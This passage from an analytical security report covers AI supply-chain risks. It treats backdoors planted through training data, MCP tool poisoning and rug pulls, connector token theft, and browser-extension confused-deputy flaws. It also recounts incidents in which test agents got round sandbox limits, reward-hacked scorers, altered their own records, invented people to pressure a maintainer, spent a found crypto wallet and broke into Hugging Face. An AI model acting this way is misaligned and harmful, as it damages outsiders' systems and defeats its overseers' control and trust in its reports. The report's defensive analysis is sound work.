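The backdoor made the models produce gibberish when the trigger appeared in their input. It did not make them leak data, write vulnerable code or ignore safety rules. An attacker could still use it to deny service to people who run a model on documents containing the trigger, but would gain little else. Anthropic said it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more complex behaviours, and noted that earlier work had found complex behaviours harder to implant. In smaller experiments in the same study, the researchers poisoned the examples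 used to fine-tune an already trained model so that it would comply with harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data.

The researchers also put the documents into the training data themselves. A real attacker would have to get them past the developer's filters, and the backdoor would have to survive later training. The result therefore points to a risk in data collection, particularly for companies that fine-tune on small sets of customer messages or public code, where an attacker might realistically plant a few hundred examples. None of these studies found a backdoor that an outside attacker had planted in a commercial model.

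Later work has made some backdoors easier to find. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, describes a scanner for backdoored models. These models tend to memorise the poisoned examples, so the scanner gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training data and tests them as possible triggers. It recovered working triggers from several kinds of model without knowing them beforehand. But it needs access to the weights, so a company can't use it on models it reaches only through a provider's service. It also works best when the trigger always leads to much the same output. A backdoor that occasionally inserts flaws into a program, and varies them, would be harder to find.

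### Provenance, signing and pinning

Provenance is the history of who made a component, from what and how. A publisher can sign a component cryptographically so that users can check who released it and whether anyone has changed it since. Pinning fixes the version a system will install, ideally with a checksum, a short value that is calculated from the file and changes if the file does. The table applies these measures, and a three-day wait before installing anything new, to the main cases. It assumes the user had pinned an earlier, clean version.

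| Case | Pinning | A three-day wait | Checking the signature or origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Would have prevented it | Would have prevented it | Could have exposed a release from outside the usual process |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Would have prevented it | Would have prevented it | No help, because the official system signed it |
| Amazon's extension | Would have prevented it | No help, because six days passed before the alarm | No help, because Amazon released it |
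| Air Security's skill | No help, because the files never changed | No help, because the attack came later | No help |
| Poisoned training data | No help if the pinned model is the poisoned one | No help unless someone finds the backdoor first | No help, because the model is genuine |

In practice, pinning dependencies worked well against package attacks. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations were unpinned and took the newest version, which exposed them as soon as the malware appeared. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that its official Docker image was unaffected by the March attack because the image's dependencies were pinned. LiteLLM itself would have been protected if its build had pinned Trivy. PyPI recommends a lock file, which records checksums as well as version numbers, because version numbers alone aren't enough.

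A pinned system doesn't receive security fixes until somebody updates the pin. A waiting period also delays fixes, so PyPI advises companies to pair it with vulnerability scanning, and some update tools skip the wait for security fixes. Waiting works only if someone finds the malware in the meantime. Users and researchers raised the alarm about the Python packages within hours, but the malicious skill on skills.sh operated for a month.

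Signing a package doesn't protect customers if an attacker controls what gets built. LiteLLM acknowledges that in October its own release system "built, signed and published" the malware. The signature was authentic, so checking it would have given a customer more reason to install the package. LiteLLM has since stopped using a stored signing key, so a thief can no longer steal one, but that wouldn't have stopped this attacker, who had no need to forge a signature.

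Signatures are still useful against impostors. If marketplaces had tied each skill to a verified publisher, ClawHavoc's imitation names would have fooled fewer people. Companies could also block all of a publisher's skills at once. Li and colleagues also propose tying the user's approval to a checksum of the skill's contents, so that any change requires new approval. If skills are updated often, users may start to approve the changes without reading them. The checksum also wouldn't cover a web page that the skill consults, so it wouldn't have stopped the Air Security attack.

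Microsoft advises companies to list every plugin, tool server, prompt template and tool description that an agent uses, and to treat the descriptions as code. The list lets a company quickly find the affected agents once someone else has discovered a hidden instruction, though it can't reveal the instruction itself. Recovery from attacks has received little attention. Only two of the safeguards that Truong-Le and colleagues identified involve recovery steps, such as revoking a component or notifying the people who installed it.

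A matching checksum confirms that a model file is the one the developer released. But the developer may know which websites the training data came from without knowing that 250 of the documents contain the same backdoor trigger. A company that downloads open weights can at least scan them, while one that uses a model through a provider's service has to rely on the provider's tests.

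## Compromised integrations: tool servers, connectors and browser extensions

A company can keep a copy of a package and check that the file hasn't changed, but it can't do this with a service that runs on another firm's computers. The office assistant has live connections to a mailbox, a calendar and a browser, and an attacker who controls one of them can harm the company without changing any files on its machines.

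Many of these connections use MCP. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) describes its three parts: the host is the program that runs the agent, the server offers the tools, and a client inside the host manages the connection to the server. A local server is a package that runs on the user's machine with the user's privileges, so it is a dependency as well as an integration. The host reaches a remote server over the internet.

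### How an agent learns what a tool does

The client requests a list of tools from each server. For each tool, the server returns a name, a plain-language description and a schema of the inputs it accepts, and the host puts these into the model's context. When the employee asks for a free hour on Thursday, the model compares the request with the descriptions, picks the calendar tool and fills in the date.

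The server's owner writes the description, and the protocol cannot check whether it is true. Padilla points out that the model still reads it as trusted context before deciding what to send.

A tool's owner can abuse the agent's trust by hiding instructions in the tool's description, an attack known as tool poisoning. For example, a currency converter's description might tell the agent to include the user's recent messages as an input, while the user sees only a correct exchange rate. Because the host loads descriptions in advance, the hidden text can influence the agent even if it never calls the tool. A timeline by Pico (2026) dates a demonstration involving WhatsApp to April 2025. Microsoft says tool poisoning has since gone from a theoretical risk to an active one, but does not say how many victims there have been.

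Truong-Le and colleagues collected 70 tool-layer attacks, 53 of which take effect when the agent selects or calls a tool. Across their full collection, 33 attacks enter through a tool's description or schema and take effect at the same point. The call is the last point at which the host can compare the tool and its inputs with the user's request.

A tool can also change after the user has approved it, which researchers call a rug pull. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) looked for changes in the public MCP registry, which listed 21,643 servers in August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one published version, 51.1% had changed what they advertised, and 40.6% had done so while keeping the same identifiers. In 370 cases (4.2%), the server had kept its name but its remote address had moved to a different host. The protocol doesn't notify people who have already installed a server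 when this happens.

Most of these changes are probably innocent, since developers reword descriptions and switch hosting companies for ordinary reasons. But the registry doesn't store tool definitions, so its history can't show whether a tool's description has become malicious. Servers that had changed silently had about three times the odds of a serious weakness in their code. Project size and age, which Kraishan found to be the strongest predictors of such weaknesses, may partly explain this.

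One server can influence how the agent uses another, because all their descriptions share a context. If a calendar server's description includes a rule about sending mail, the model may apply it to another company's mail tool, even though that tool works correctly. Microsoft calls this cross-server instruction override. The mail server's log would show only a valid request from an authorised user. Even a trivial tool can therefore put a company's mailbox at risk, and the company can't judge that risk by examining the mail server alone.

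The connecting software may also have an ordinary bug, such as command injection, where a server builds an operating system command from received text that itself contains a command. The model may have copied that text from a hostile web page, so indirect prompt injection can let an attacker exploit a bug they couldn't otherwise reach.

Another bug lets an outsider use the server to send requests to addresses on its owner's private network. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a researcher's account that Google, JPMorgan, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and an Indonesian city had fixed this bug in their servers. Programmers have known for years how to prevent both kinds of bug, but nobody has a reliable way to stop a model from relying on a false description.

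### How common the weaknesses are

Microsoft counted 99 CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of known software flaws) in MCP software for 2025. *MCP Security Through the Lens of CVE Data and Breach Analysis* summarises a study of them by Arve Kjoelen, McAfee's former head of security, who found that about 60% came from command injection. He also found that the MCP flaws tended to be more severe than those in other software, including other AI software.

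Counts for 2026 disagree. Pico gives more than 40 CVEs for January to April, which would be a slightly higher rate than in 2025. Dumbris (2026), in *Q1 2026 MCP CVE Roundup*, lists nine for January to March and says there were none in 2024 or 2025. That zero can't be right for MCP software as a whole, because Kjoelen analysed 99. Dumbris must have used a much narrower definition or missed most of the records. CVE counts also rise when more researchers look for flaws, and they normally leave out deliberately malicious servers, because a CVE records a flaw in a product.

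Surveys of the servers themselves come closer to measuring how common the problems are. Padilla sent test requests to live servers in July 2026, and Kraishan ran a scanner over source code. Oliveira and Fiser used AI to search code for flaws in *Hunt Them All*. Aleinikov's *MCP Server Security Best Practices & OAuth Guide (2026 Data)* (2026) reports how many servers have authentication, meaning they check who is calling. Such checks are often based on OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorise a program to use another service without giving the program a password.

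| Survey | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Padilla | 414 live servers | 91.8% lacked OAuth; 68 reportable vulnerabilities |
| Aleinikov | 8,774 remote servers | 53% had no authentication |
| Kraishan | Source code of 14,353 servers | 9.57% appeared open to the network without authentication |
| Oliveira and Fiser | More than 19,000 code repositories | 4.1% of the flaws that AI identified were exploitable |

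The figures on authentication differ because they measure different things. A server without OAuth may still require a key, and one that only reports the weather may need neither. Kraishan's census also includes many servers that run locally and are not exposed to the internet. More worryingly, Padilla found that 687 tools on the live servers could run operating system commands with no access control.

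Raw scanner results also need correcting. Kraishan checked 42 flagged cases of each of seven weaknesses by hand. Of the apparent network exposures, 30 were real, which reduces the 9.57% to about 6.8%. Of the apparent command injections, only seven were real. After these corrections, the share of servers with a serious weakness fell from 11.1% to about 7.6%. This estimate is conservative because the method removes false alarms but does not add flaws the scanner missed. Popularity was a poor guide to safety, as servers with more GitHub stars were only slightly less likely to have a serious weakness.

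Many servers don't last long. Padilla found that 41.6% of the servers confirmed in one round of measurement were gone three days later. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) reports that the security company OX found expired domains among 15,465 publicly listed servers. Whoever registers an expired domain may receive requests from agents that still have the old address. *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (Zorz, 2026) reports that coding agents install abandoned servers they know from their training data, and that nobody is fixing the serious flaws in these servers.

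### Connectors and the Salesloft Drift breach

An attacker may find it easier to steal an agent's credentials than to fool the agent. A connector links a product to a customer's account with another service. The customer approves the link once, and the service issues a token, usually through OAuth. The connector can then use the account without a password or a second login step until the token expires or someone revokes it, which may be months later.

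Drift, an AI chat product from the sales software company Salesloft, talks to visitors on a company's website and passes promising ones to the sales staff. Many customers had therefore connected it to their records in Salesforce, a widely used customer database. Attackers broke into Salesloft's systems, obtained the access tokens for these connections, and used them in August 2025 to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts. Google's threat analysts estimated that the breach potentially affected more than 700 organisations, several of them security companies.

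The attackers used valid tokens belonging to Drift, an application that Salesforce customers had approved, so they didn't have to break into Salesforce itself. They searched the copied records for passwords and cloud keys, which could give access to other systems. They also used tokens from Drift's email connection to read a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August, at least ten days after the copying began.

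The attackers did not need to send the chatbot a hostile prompt, so a model immune to prompt injection would not have stopped them. The same attack could have happened to a product with no AI. However, an assistant becomes more useful with every account it can reach, so companies have a reason to grant it many tokens with broad rights. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list over-broad tokens as a typical precondition for attacks that move from one cloud service to another.

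MCP servers can mishandle tokens too. On 20 October, the MCP project disclosed five flaws in its official TypeScript software kit for building servers and clients, according to KIberblick's *MCP-SDK* (2026). One flaw let a server accept tokens issued for a different service, and another could send one client's answers to a different client. Kraishan also looked for servers that forward a caller's token to another service. The other service's records then attribute the action to the token's original holder, so an investigator may blame the wrong party.

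### Browser extensions that use the assistant's access

Claude in Chrome (formerly Claude for Chrome) is a browser extension that can read pages, click and fill in forms on sites where the user is already signed in. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome*, users can have Claude ask before it acts, or let it work through a task with a safety check before each action.

In late April 2026, the security company LayerX reported a flaw in Claude's browser extension that it called ClaudeBleed. Another extension, even one with no permissions, could give Claude any instruction and have it act in the user's Gmail, Google Drive or GitHub account. Anthropic responded in May by limiting such requests to nine built-in tasks.

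In July another security company, Manifold Security, published evidence that Anthropic's patch was not enough. The Hacker News (2026) reports that any extension able to run code on Claude's website could still trigger the nine tasks. Three of those tasks exposed the user's Gmail, most recent Google Doc (with its comments) and calendar. The flaw was less serious than ClaudeBleed because an attacker could no longer write the instructions. According to Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026), the patch limited the requests Claude would accept without restricting which extensions could send them.

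Manifold rated the flaw on CVSS, a standard ten-point severity scale. It scored 7.7 (high) with the default setting, which required the user to approve the task before Claude read anything. The score rose to 9.6 (critical) with "Act without asking" switched on, when Claude carried out the task silently. The user's chance to refuse accounts for the whole difference, but Malwarebytes warns that the user may see only a brief, normal-looking request.

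Manifold had reported the flaw on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged it the next day, then closed the report because it was already tracking the underlying problem under ClaudeBleed, which it said "remains open pending a complete fix." Before 9 June, Anthropic marked its internal record of that problem as resolved, but Manifold and The Hacker News both found the flaw still present in version 1.0.80, the current release in July. As of 14 July, Anthropic had neither patched the flaw nor responded publicly. It also closed a second report, about how the extension sets its approval mode, saying that only the extension itself could use that route.

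The main flaw fits better among compromised integrations than under indirect prompt injection, where Manifold classified it. Claude followed a prompt written by Anthropic, and the extension failed to check who had sent the request. Manifold got the same result with three Claude models. GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026) reports that the extension left beta in late August, with built-in defences against prompt injection. Defences that look for hostile text would do little against this flaw, because the request contains none.

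A malicious extension can do harm without any AI, but an assistant can give it access to sites the browser would otherwise keep it from. Browsers limit which sites an extension can touch, so one that may run only on Claude's website can't open the user's mail. The extension can get around that limit by triggering Claude, which can open it. This makes Claude a confused deputy, as LayerX said in describing ClaudeBleed.

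Other products have had the same weakness. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) describes tests in which the security company Forever Security used a single extension against Claude in Chrome and the assistants built into Chrome, Edge, Opera Neon and Perplexity's Comet. The extension could direct every assistant except Chrome's own, where it could read files and switch on the camera and microphone. Google fixed the Chrome flaw in January 2026, and Microsoft fixed the Edge flaw in July. These attacks were demonstrations, and each required the user to have installed the attacker's extension.

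In November, Forever Security showed that an extension could also make Claude Desktop run code on the user's computer through Dispatch, a feature that passes on tasks from a phone. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026), the extension in the test could also answer Claude's requests for approval. The researchers say Anthropic told them it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of October. According to its help page in early November, Dispatch was closed to new users but still available to some existing ones. The researchers believe two other Claude features share the design, but they have not published a test of either.

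### What new rules and registry checks can fix

The version of MCP dated 28 July 2026 addresses some server problems. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) reports that it makes OAuth 2.1 mandatory and removes a feature that let servers initiate prompts. The internet company Akamai expects the new version to also create risks. The client now keeps the record of a task's progress, and an attacker who altered it might take over the task or access data without permission.

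Padilla's tests took place in the month the new version was due, so they provide a baseline for judging it. A new specification doesn't update servers that are already running, and Aleinikov still reported in December that 53% of remote servers had no authentication. Software updates may not be enough either, since KIberblick warns that for three of the five flaws in the TypeScript kit, developers must also change their own code or settings.

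OAuth helps a server identify its caller, but it doesn't help the agent judge whether the server is honest. A hostile server can require a login and still return a poisoned description. The registries or the client would have to protect against that, and so far the registries have done little. Pico reports that nine of 11 marketplaces accepted poisoned test submissions, and OX found no marketplace vetting of the servers it examined. Kraishan adds that these registries largely lack the signing, proof of origin and automated malware checks common in older package registries.

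Microsoft recommends that companies verify a server's signature and origin before installing it, scan registries for instructions hidden in tool descriptions, and watch for changes to approved definitions. Scanning is the least certain of these measures. Truong-Le and colleagues examined one study that tested a filter against poisoned descriptions and rated the filter's protection as limited.

Checking a tool's description for changes is more reliable because nobody has to recognise an attack. The client can tie the user's approval to a checksum of the description, as Li and colleagues propose for skills, and block the tool if the text changes. This works only if the original description wasn't malicious.

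However, the checksum covers only the text. A remote server can start copying everything it receives without changing its description, and the client cannot inspect the server's code. The company can also pin the code of a local server, but with a remote one it has to assume that the owner, or anyone who breaks into the owner's systems, can use whatever data and tokens the tool receives. Before connecting the office assistant to a remote server, the company should therefore decide which of the employee's files and messages it could accept being leaked.

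## Agents that break into systems with no attacker directing them

An agent can break into a system even if nobody has hijacked it, tampered with its components or told it to attack anyone. This happens when the obvious way of doing a legitimate task fails and the agent tries something that would be an intrusion if a person did it. The office assistant that logs in to the supplier's website with somebody else's password is a small example. The best-documented case is from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing attacked another company while trying to pass the test.

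### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. On 16 July, the company announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an "autonomous AI agent system" had broken into part of its production infrastructure. Hugging Face did not know whose system it was. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents were its own.

OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could attack software, using a benchmark called ExploitGym. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent has to exploit a particular vulnerability in a program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity to see the models' full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox with no direct access to the internet.

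The agents got around both restrictions. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a safety research group. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the investigation, attributes roughly 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on the market.

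According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They gained full control of at least one machine and obtained production credentials and some internal data. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had altered the public models or datasets on its platform. The agents also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services.

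The dates in the table come from the technical report and from OpenAI's shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI notices an agent exchanging messages and agents using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run, but they decide it need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that someone has taken administrator control of an internal service, and shuts it down |
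| 7 July | The cyber tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents regain access to the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19 July | Agents gain administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, and an alert starts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion and informs Hugging Face |

OpenAI therefore learned what its agents had done a week after the breach ended. On 17 July it had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had already gone to the FBI by the time OpenAI realized its agents were responsible.

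The warnings in May, June and early July did not reach the right people in a form they understood. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know that agents had been communicating, or what that meant. It concedes that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

### What the agents were after

OpenAI first said that the models attacked Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. According to the later investigation, many of them did so to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of the first messages, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and inferred that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended vulnerability. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

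Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully. Common Dreams quotes Peter Wildeford, of the AI Policy Institute, saying that the attack happened because the model "wanted to do well on an exam". This explains most of the evidence, but not why some agents gave up their own chance of passing to get information for the rest.

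In their written reasoning, the agents often described the attack as outside their task. A few refused to take part, and one vetoed another's proposal to email a real researcher and ask for access to data. More often, agents that objected continued anyway. One acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Some agents also tried to alter the records of their own work, mainly to mislead the automatic scorer. Wijk and colleagues searched the transcripts for agents that had considered alerting a person and found between three and six, none of which did so.

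The investigation was narrow. Its three authors spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and looked almost entirely at 7 to 13 July. OpenAI set the dates and could remove non-public information, although the authors stand by their conclusions. They did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or the later attack on its own systems, so the only detailed account of either comes from OpenAI.

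### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

Within a week of OpenAI's announcement, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models, had its own incident. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes a routine evaluation in which agents had to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. The Institute ran the evaluation 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

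In the most serious sequence, an agent that nobody had hijacked tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. The agent also sent real people messages and files meant to get them, or their coding assistants, to run harmful code. It tried to hijack other AI systems by planting instructions where they might pick them up.

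The behaviour started on 25 July. An alert about unusual data transfers came on the morning of 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour. The Institute found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only a person's vigilance prevented it.

Several conditions limit what these results show. The Institute had deliberately allowed internet access to let agents download tools, so none had to escape from anything. It had also turned off the developers' cyber safeguards. The instructions did not tell agents to keep away from outsiders or avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that the challenge had no solution within the rules. The Institute can't yet say to what extent the agents mistook real people and websites for part of the exercise, a plausible confusion in a test built around a simulated network.

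The counts are also limited evidence about individual models. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%). However, a single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort, and later agents found and reused what it had left online, so the runs were not independent. The other five models had only 44 runs between them, or about nine each. A model that misbehaved in a quarter of its runs would still have about an 8% chance of completing nine without incident.

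The Institute mentions that Anthropic has reported incidents too, so the problem is not confined to one developer's models.

### OpenAI's other cases

In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had written to DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents were sharing tips on how to cheat in OpenAI's tests. The agents may not have needed to break in, since wikis usually invite strangers to edit, but a person who filled someone else's site with thousands of messages would still be abusing it.

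OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode publicly. On 16 September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. Misalignment here means a model acting against the intentions of the people who develop or use it. By 16 October the list had grown to 19 cases, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). The cases dated from January to 6 October. Most had happened in May or June, and OpenAI took months to discover or disclose them.

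The four cases that OpenAI added in mid-October all dated from June, and the company did not learn of three of them until August or September. It rated two of the four as critical. In one, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website after getting past the controls that had blocked it. In the other, a model that was looking up public data went on to access and change internal systems. In a third case, on 26 June, a model in the GPT-5.6 Sol family found a cryptocurrency wallet its testers had not given it and spent money from it to finish a task. Its reasoning included the question of whether this was ethical, followed by a description of the funds as "effectively abandoned". OpenAI discovered the incident in September.

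The published list is not a reliable count of break-ins, because it includes other behaviour, such as an automated grader that tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings, and because one case can affect several organisations. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned agent activity by 26 September, though a notification doesn't mean that an agent broke in.

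### What caused the attacks

The two well-documented incidents had some conditions in common and differed in others.

| Condition | OpenAI's tests | UK AI Security Institute's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Blocked, but agents got round the controls | Allowed |
| Developers' cyber safeguards | Off | Off |
| Instructions | A light, general system prompt | No limits on internet use or on deceiving people |
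| Difficulty | No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks | Hard, and in some runs apparently impossible |
| How staff found out | A general security alert | A general security alert |

Weak isolation and the missing safeguards help explain how far OpenAI's agents got. OpenAI says its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face, but the company improved that monitoring with knowledge of the incident. Weak isolation can't explain why agents attack, since the Institute's agents had open internet access and most runs still went as intended. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent a repeat.

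There is good evidence that task pressure played a part. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join in, perhaps because they had more time to exhaust legitimate approaches. But pressure was not necessary, since some of the Institute's agents went out of bounds even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge properly. It was not sufficient either, since only about 700 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched attacked Hugging Face.

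Missing limits also mattered, but the agents' reasoning shows that many saw where the limits were, so failing to see them probably wasn't the reason. After the incident, OpenAI repeated the ExploitGym tests with the system prompt and surrounding program that it uses for ChatGPT, and the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. The prompt and program changed together, so it is unclear which made the difference. The result suggests that the same model may behave much better in a finished product than in a bare test.

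Other agents could weaken what restraint an agent showed. One agent paused because Hugging Face was outside its instructions, then continued when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The message resembles the false claims of authority between agents that Microsoft warns about, but no attacker was behind it.

The remaining factor is the models' aims, which depend largely on training. OpenAI names four patterns that contributed: reward hacking, persistence at seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that the task's designers did not intend. OpenAI reviewed the main model's training and found that agents had probed their surroundings more often as training went on. Some of this probing earned rewards. For example, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program was rewarded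 after it broke into the place where the original was stored and copied it.

The hospital data case supports the same conclusion, because an automatic grader marked some of the model's answers correct despite how the model had obtained the data. Forlini cites the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who argues that cheats like this become more likely when a scoring program misses one and rewards it.

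An agent can do all of this without intending harm, simply because it gives outsiders' interests too little weight when it is stuck. Greenblatt reports that the agents at OpenAI rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer. The Institute's agent did deceive people, which the Institute regards as a by-product of pursuing the task.

The reports best support a combination of causes. Training had rewarded some agents for getting results by improper routes, and very hard tasks gave them a reason to look for such routes. Open or poorly blocked internet access then put other people's systems within reach, and nobody was watching closely enough to intervene. OpenAI's technical report calls the Hugging Face attack an outlier that arose from "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". That may be true of the attack's scale, but it is less convincing for the behaviour, because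 the rest of OpenAI's list includes an agent spending a stranger's cryptocurrency, which doesn't require 700 other agents.

It is harder to say how often this would happen in ordinary use. Both incidents took place in evaluations without the usual safeguards, and the Institute sees no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. The present risk that a company's office assistant would carry out an attack like the one on Hugging Face is probably low. The milder version, in which an assistant uses a password it happens to find, takes far less skill and persistence.

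### Whether this is a security failure

One can reasonably argue that such cases don't belong in a security taxonomy. Security is traditionally about adversaries, and here there is none to identify, deter or prosecute. The remedy also lies partly in training, which a security team doesn't control. The law may treat these cases differently too. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins says the law on AI-enabled hacking is unclear, because the offence depends on knowingly breaking in, and OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face.

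OpenAI long followed this division. In a statement reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI says it has historically treated misalignment "largely as a research question", to be reported in research publications. It handled the Hugging Face attack as a security incident because of its effect on OpenAI and others.

The opposing argument is that Hugging Face, the victim, would have had to respond in the same way even if it had known that nobody ordered the intrusion. It saw stolen credentials, hostile code and an intruder moving through its network. It revoked the credentials, rebuilt the compromised machines, hired forensic specialists and reported the matter to law enforcement. It could not tell from its own records that nobody had ordered the intrusion, and it speculated that the attacker was using either a jailbroken commercial model or an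 unrestricted open-weight one. When it tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests.

A breach should count as a security failure even if no adversary was involved. Otherwise, Hugging Face could not have classified its own breach until OpenAI came forward, though the private code would have been just as exposed in the meantime. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in an incident monitor with AI-generated assessments, sensibly lists the case under both digital security and safety.

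The label also affects disclosure. OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents' role on the day it discovered the connection, and told the public a day later. It classed the wiki episode as misalignment, and the public learned of it from outside researchers. OpenAI argued, fairly, that the industry had no standard for disclosing such behaviour, but security teams already have a working rule of telling people when someone has entered their systems. Those people need to change their passwords whether the intrusion came from a criminal or a test.

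The case for inclusion is therefore stronger if the class is defined by what happens to the outsider. Hugging Face's breach, the wallet payment and the hospital download all belong in it, because an agent used or took something without the owner's permission. The Institute's cases belong there as attempted attacks. The wiki is a borderline case, and the grader's fraudulent reports are dishonesty rather than intrusion. It still makes sense to keep the class separate from deliberate attacks, because these incidents need a different kind of investigation. The victim of an ordinary break-in looks for the attacker's motive and next target, but here the explanation is in the task, the training and the transcripts, all of which belong to whoever was running the agent.

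## Models used as attack tools

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to, but criminals and spies were already directing models to carry out similar attacks. About ten months earlier, Anthropic had found a group that it links to the Chinese state using Claude to break into companies and government agencies.

An attacker can use a model as an adviser, a writer of malicious code, a component that malware queries while running, or an operator that carries out stages of a break-in. The roles differ mainly in how much work they leave to the attacker. An adviser leaves nearly all of it, while an operator may leave only choosing the target and using whatever it steals. A single campaign often combines several roles.

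### Advice

Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that attackers most often use models as other people do, to look up information and troubleshoot. The attacker still chooses the victim, sends the messages and carries out the break-in.

Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in February 2026 that a group it calls UNC6418 used Gemini to look for email addresses and account credentials. Shortly afterwards, the group targeted all of those accounts with phishing, meaning fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords or installing malware. The campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. The case is useful because it connects questions put to a model with a later attack, whereas a provider can often see only the questions.

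Advice from a model can also help attackers work outside their specialism. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that a suspected Chinese group attacking Windows systems had asked Gemini about cloud services it knew less well. But attackers could get many of these answers from a search engine or a colleague, so the benefit is mostly speed. As of February 2026, Google had not seen any state-backed group gain a breakthrough capability from AI.

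### Malicious code

When a model writes the code, the attacker decides what the program should do, tests it and chooses where to use it. The best-known case is a zero-day exploit that Google disclosed on 11 May 2026, the first it attributed to AI-assisted development.

The exploit let an attacker who already had a valid password bypass the second login step in a popular open-source administration tool. Criminals planned to use it against many victims at once. Google reported the flaw to the tool's maker, which fixed it, and Google believes this may have prevented the attack. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals' errors probably interfered with their use of the exploit.

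Google has "high confidence" that an AI model helped the attackers find the flaw and write the exploit, though it doesn't think the model was Gemini. The script contained tutorial-style explanations and a made-up severity score. Both are good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and asked a model for the code.

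Google also argues that language models are good at finding this kind of flaw. The developer had written an exception that contradicted the purpose of the login rules. Conventional scanners look for crashes and unsafe handling of input, but this code ran without errors. A model can infer from the code what the developer intended and detect the contradiction.

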